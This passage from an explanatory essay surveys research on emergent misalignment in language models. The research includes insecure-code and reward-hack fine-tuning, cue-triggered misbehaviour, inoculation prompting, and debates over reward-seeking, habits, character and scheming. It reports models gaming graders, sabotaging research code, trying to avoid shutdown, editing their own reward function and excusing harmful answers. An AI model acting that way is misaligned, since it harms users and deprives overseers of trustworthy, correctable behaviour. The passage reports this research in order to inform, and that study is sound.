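A model can also become worse in ways unrelated to graders. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said that AI should rule over people. On eight questions chosen to bring out such answers, it gave them about 20% of the time. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Misalignment"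 is the field's word for AI behavior that conflicts with what people intend.

Cheating can have the same effect. Also in 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues built School of Reward Hacks, a collection of about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming a stated scoring rule. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes a typical task, a thank-you note that the grader scores by counting phrases such as "grateful". The examples were harmless, but after training on them GPT-4.1 sometimes wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator or tried to avoid being shut down. It also preferred less knowledgeable graders, which fits a broader tendency to seek high scores.

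Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the spread with both the insecure code and Taylor's examples in *Inoculation Prompting*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced it by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

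In these studies, researchers wrote or collected the bad examples. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training. They taught a model about possible cheats, then applied reinforcement learning in programming environments that the company actually used. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research code, although nobody had rewarded either behavior.

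In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment after narrow training varies a great deal from one test question to another, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly. Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment without harmful examples, by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. So a model's bad answers after narrow training don't prove that it learned a general disposition to do harm from harmful examples.

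Khursheed and colleagues found that cheating spread less. They trained the small model gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning in programming environments where it could cheat. On one set of impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from 3% to 38%, but on the text tasks from School of Reward Hacks it rose only slightly. The researchers also trained models that had first learned a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations. These models also learned to cheat at programming, but they cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on the text tasks. Similarly, the children in Hartshorne and May's study could be dishonest in one setting and honest in another.

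### Misbehavior that waits for a cue

OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behavior after misalignment had spread from bad examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) suspected that such repairs partly hide the problem, so in *Conditional misalignment* they tested repaired models on questions that resembled the harmful training.

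In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The misaligned answers weren't about recipes, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish, but this behavior appeared only when the prompt alluded to fish or the sea.

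The researchers got a similar result by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% with an instruction to format its answer as Python text. Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the formatting instruction was only 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.

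A developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions could therefore miss most of the misbehavior. Dependence on a cue also makes it harder to say whether a disposition is general. The fish-trained model behaved badly in conversations that had little to do with cooking, but only when the right cue was present.

### Saying that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep learned cheating from spreading without removing the bad examples. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the bad behavior, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model on programs that passed one visible test by storing its answer. A model trained with instructions asking for programs that pass only that test later wrote correct programs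 more often and cheated less than one trained on the same programs without those instructions.

Tan and colleagues showed that the method can be selective. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training instructions said the model always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English but often kept the capitals. If they said it always uses capitals, it later answered in Spanish without them.

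Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, so the training has less to change. In the softmax example of honest work and cheating, training the system to imitate a cheat raises the number for cheating in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the system would have cheated anyway. That factor is 0.95 if p is 5%, but only 0.10 if an instruction to cheat has already raised p to 90%. A real model is far more complicated, but Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually prevented more of it afterward.

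The method has worked well in several tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly every time with the added instruction and almost never without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that permission to cheat during reinforcement learning prevented most of the wider misbehavior, even though the model still learned to cheat. Developers can give an honest reason for the permission. In one example reproduced by Hu and colleagues, they ask the model to exploit flaws because this will help them understand their training environments.

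But small changes in wording can greatly weaken the method. Wichers and colleagues reduced flattery in a math tutor by telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct worked much less well.

The instruction can also become a cue for the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched details of Hitler's life, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler nearly every time they were given that instruction. Without it they almost never did, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. Some also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character, presumably because the two instructions shared so many words.

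These results may understate how well inoculation works in practice, because most of the models were trained on text written by other models, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own outputs. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, the exact training instruction still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, about half as often as after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer produced any.

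### A goal, a bundle of habits or a character?

Researchers disagree about what a model acquires when it learns to cheat. Some think it acquires the goal of getting reward. Højmark and colleagues think reinforcement learning favors this goal because working out what the grader rewards helps on almost any task, whereas a trick for one kind of test helps only on that kind.

Alex Turner, who had also worked on the theorem about keeping options open, rejected the idea that this happens by default. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. Training needn't strengthen any thought about reward, because the robot wasn't thinking about reward when it acted. Turner would call an agent a reward optimizer only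 if it reliably chose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He expected training to produce many habits tied to situations rather than a reward optimizer.

Turner has since revised part of this argument. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he acknowledges that language models, unlike his robot, have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. But he maintains that cheating on a test differs from pursuing the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model led step by step toward worse cheating was able to change its own reward function, but did so in only 8 of 33,000 attempts. One reader proposed a middle position, that models such as o3 "want" to solve the task, but that "solve" here means something closer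 to what earns reward than to what people intended.

According to a third view, training changes which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters from human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. When training rewards an answer, the model becomes more like a character who would give it. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so rewarding such code makes the model more malicious in general. If the customer asked for the holes, writing them shows only that the character is helpful. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully.

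Measurements inside models support this view. The OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity that was also strong when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern could increase misalignment, and weakening it could reduce misalignment. A later OpenAI report, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that other patterns become weaker in misaligned models, and that restoring some of them improves the models' behavior.

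Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why ordinary training results can't settle the dispute. A model that seeks reward, a model with the right set of habits and a model with some unrelated long-term goal could all earn high scores. They call the last kind a schemer, because it behaves well in training only so that it can gain influence later. The accounts make different predictions once something changes:

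| | Goal of getting reward | Habits | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader wants something else | Behavior follows the grader | Little changes at first | Depends on how much the character cares about grades |
| Developers permit the cheat during training | Little changes, because the reward is the same | The cheat becomes tied to the permission | The cheat no longer implies bad character, so it spreads less |
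| No grader is present | Behavior loses its guide | Cheating continues where tasks resemble training | The same traits appear everywhere |

The broken promises suggest that the late o3 checkpoint, at least, had a goal of getting reward. They also suggest that solving the task wasn't its main goal, because it usually gave up the task once it expected the grader to favor honesty. But the experiment doesn't meet Turner's stricter test, since the model could get reward only through its work. The same behavior could come from a well-practiced habit of considering what the grader will reward, or from playing the role of an AI system that cares about grades, a type of character it would have encountered in human writing.

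The success of inoculation is hard to explain if only reward matters, because giving permission doesn't change the reward. It fits the character view well. But a stable character shouldn't turn malicious at the mention of a fishing trip, so the effect of such cues is better explained by habits, or perhaps by several characters that appear in different settings. Dubiński and colleagues lean toward the explanation with several characters.

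Khursheed and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can also keep most of a good character while making exceptions to it. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. By the end, models that had learned the constitution gave harmful answers nearly as often as the others, but lied hardly any more than before on a separate test. In 92% of the harmful cases, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b, which had not learned the constitution. People who excuse a theft while believing that stealing is wrong do something similar. Developers can't fix this simply by punishing bad reasoning, because penalizing a model's admissions can change them more than it changes the conduct.

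The prediction about a missing grader matters most for safety and is the hardest to test, since a model may assume that any experiment is graded. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that a reward-seeker would probably behave in use much as it did in training, and that its unwanted aims would be more limited than a schemer's. That would make reward-seeking less dangerous than scheming, but it also means that a reward-seeker's good behavior depends on its belief that it is still being graded.
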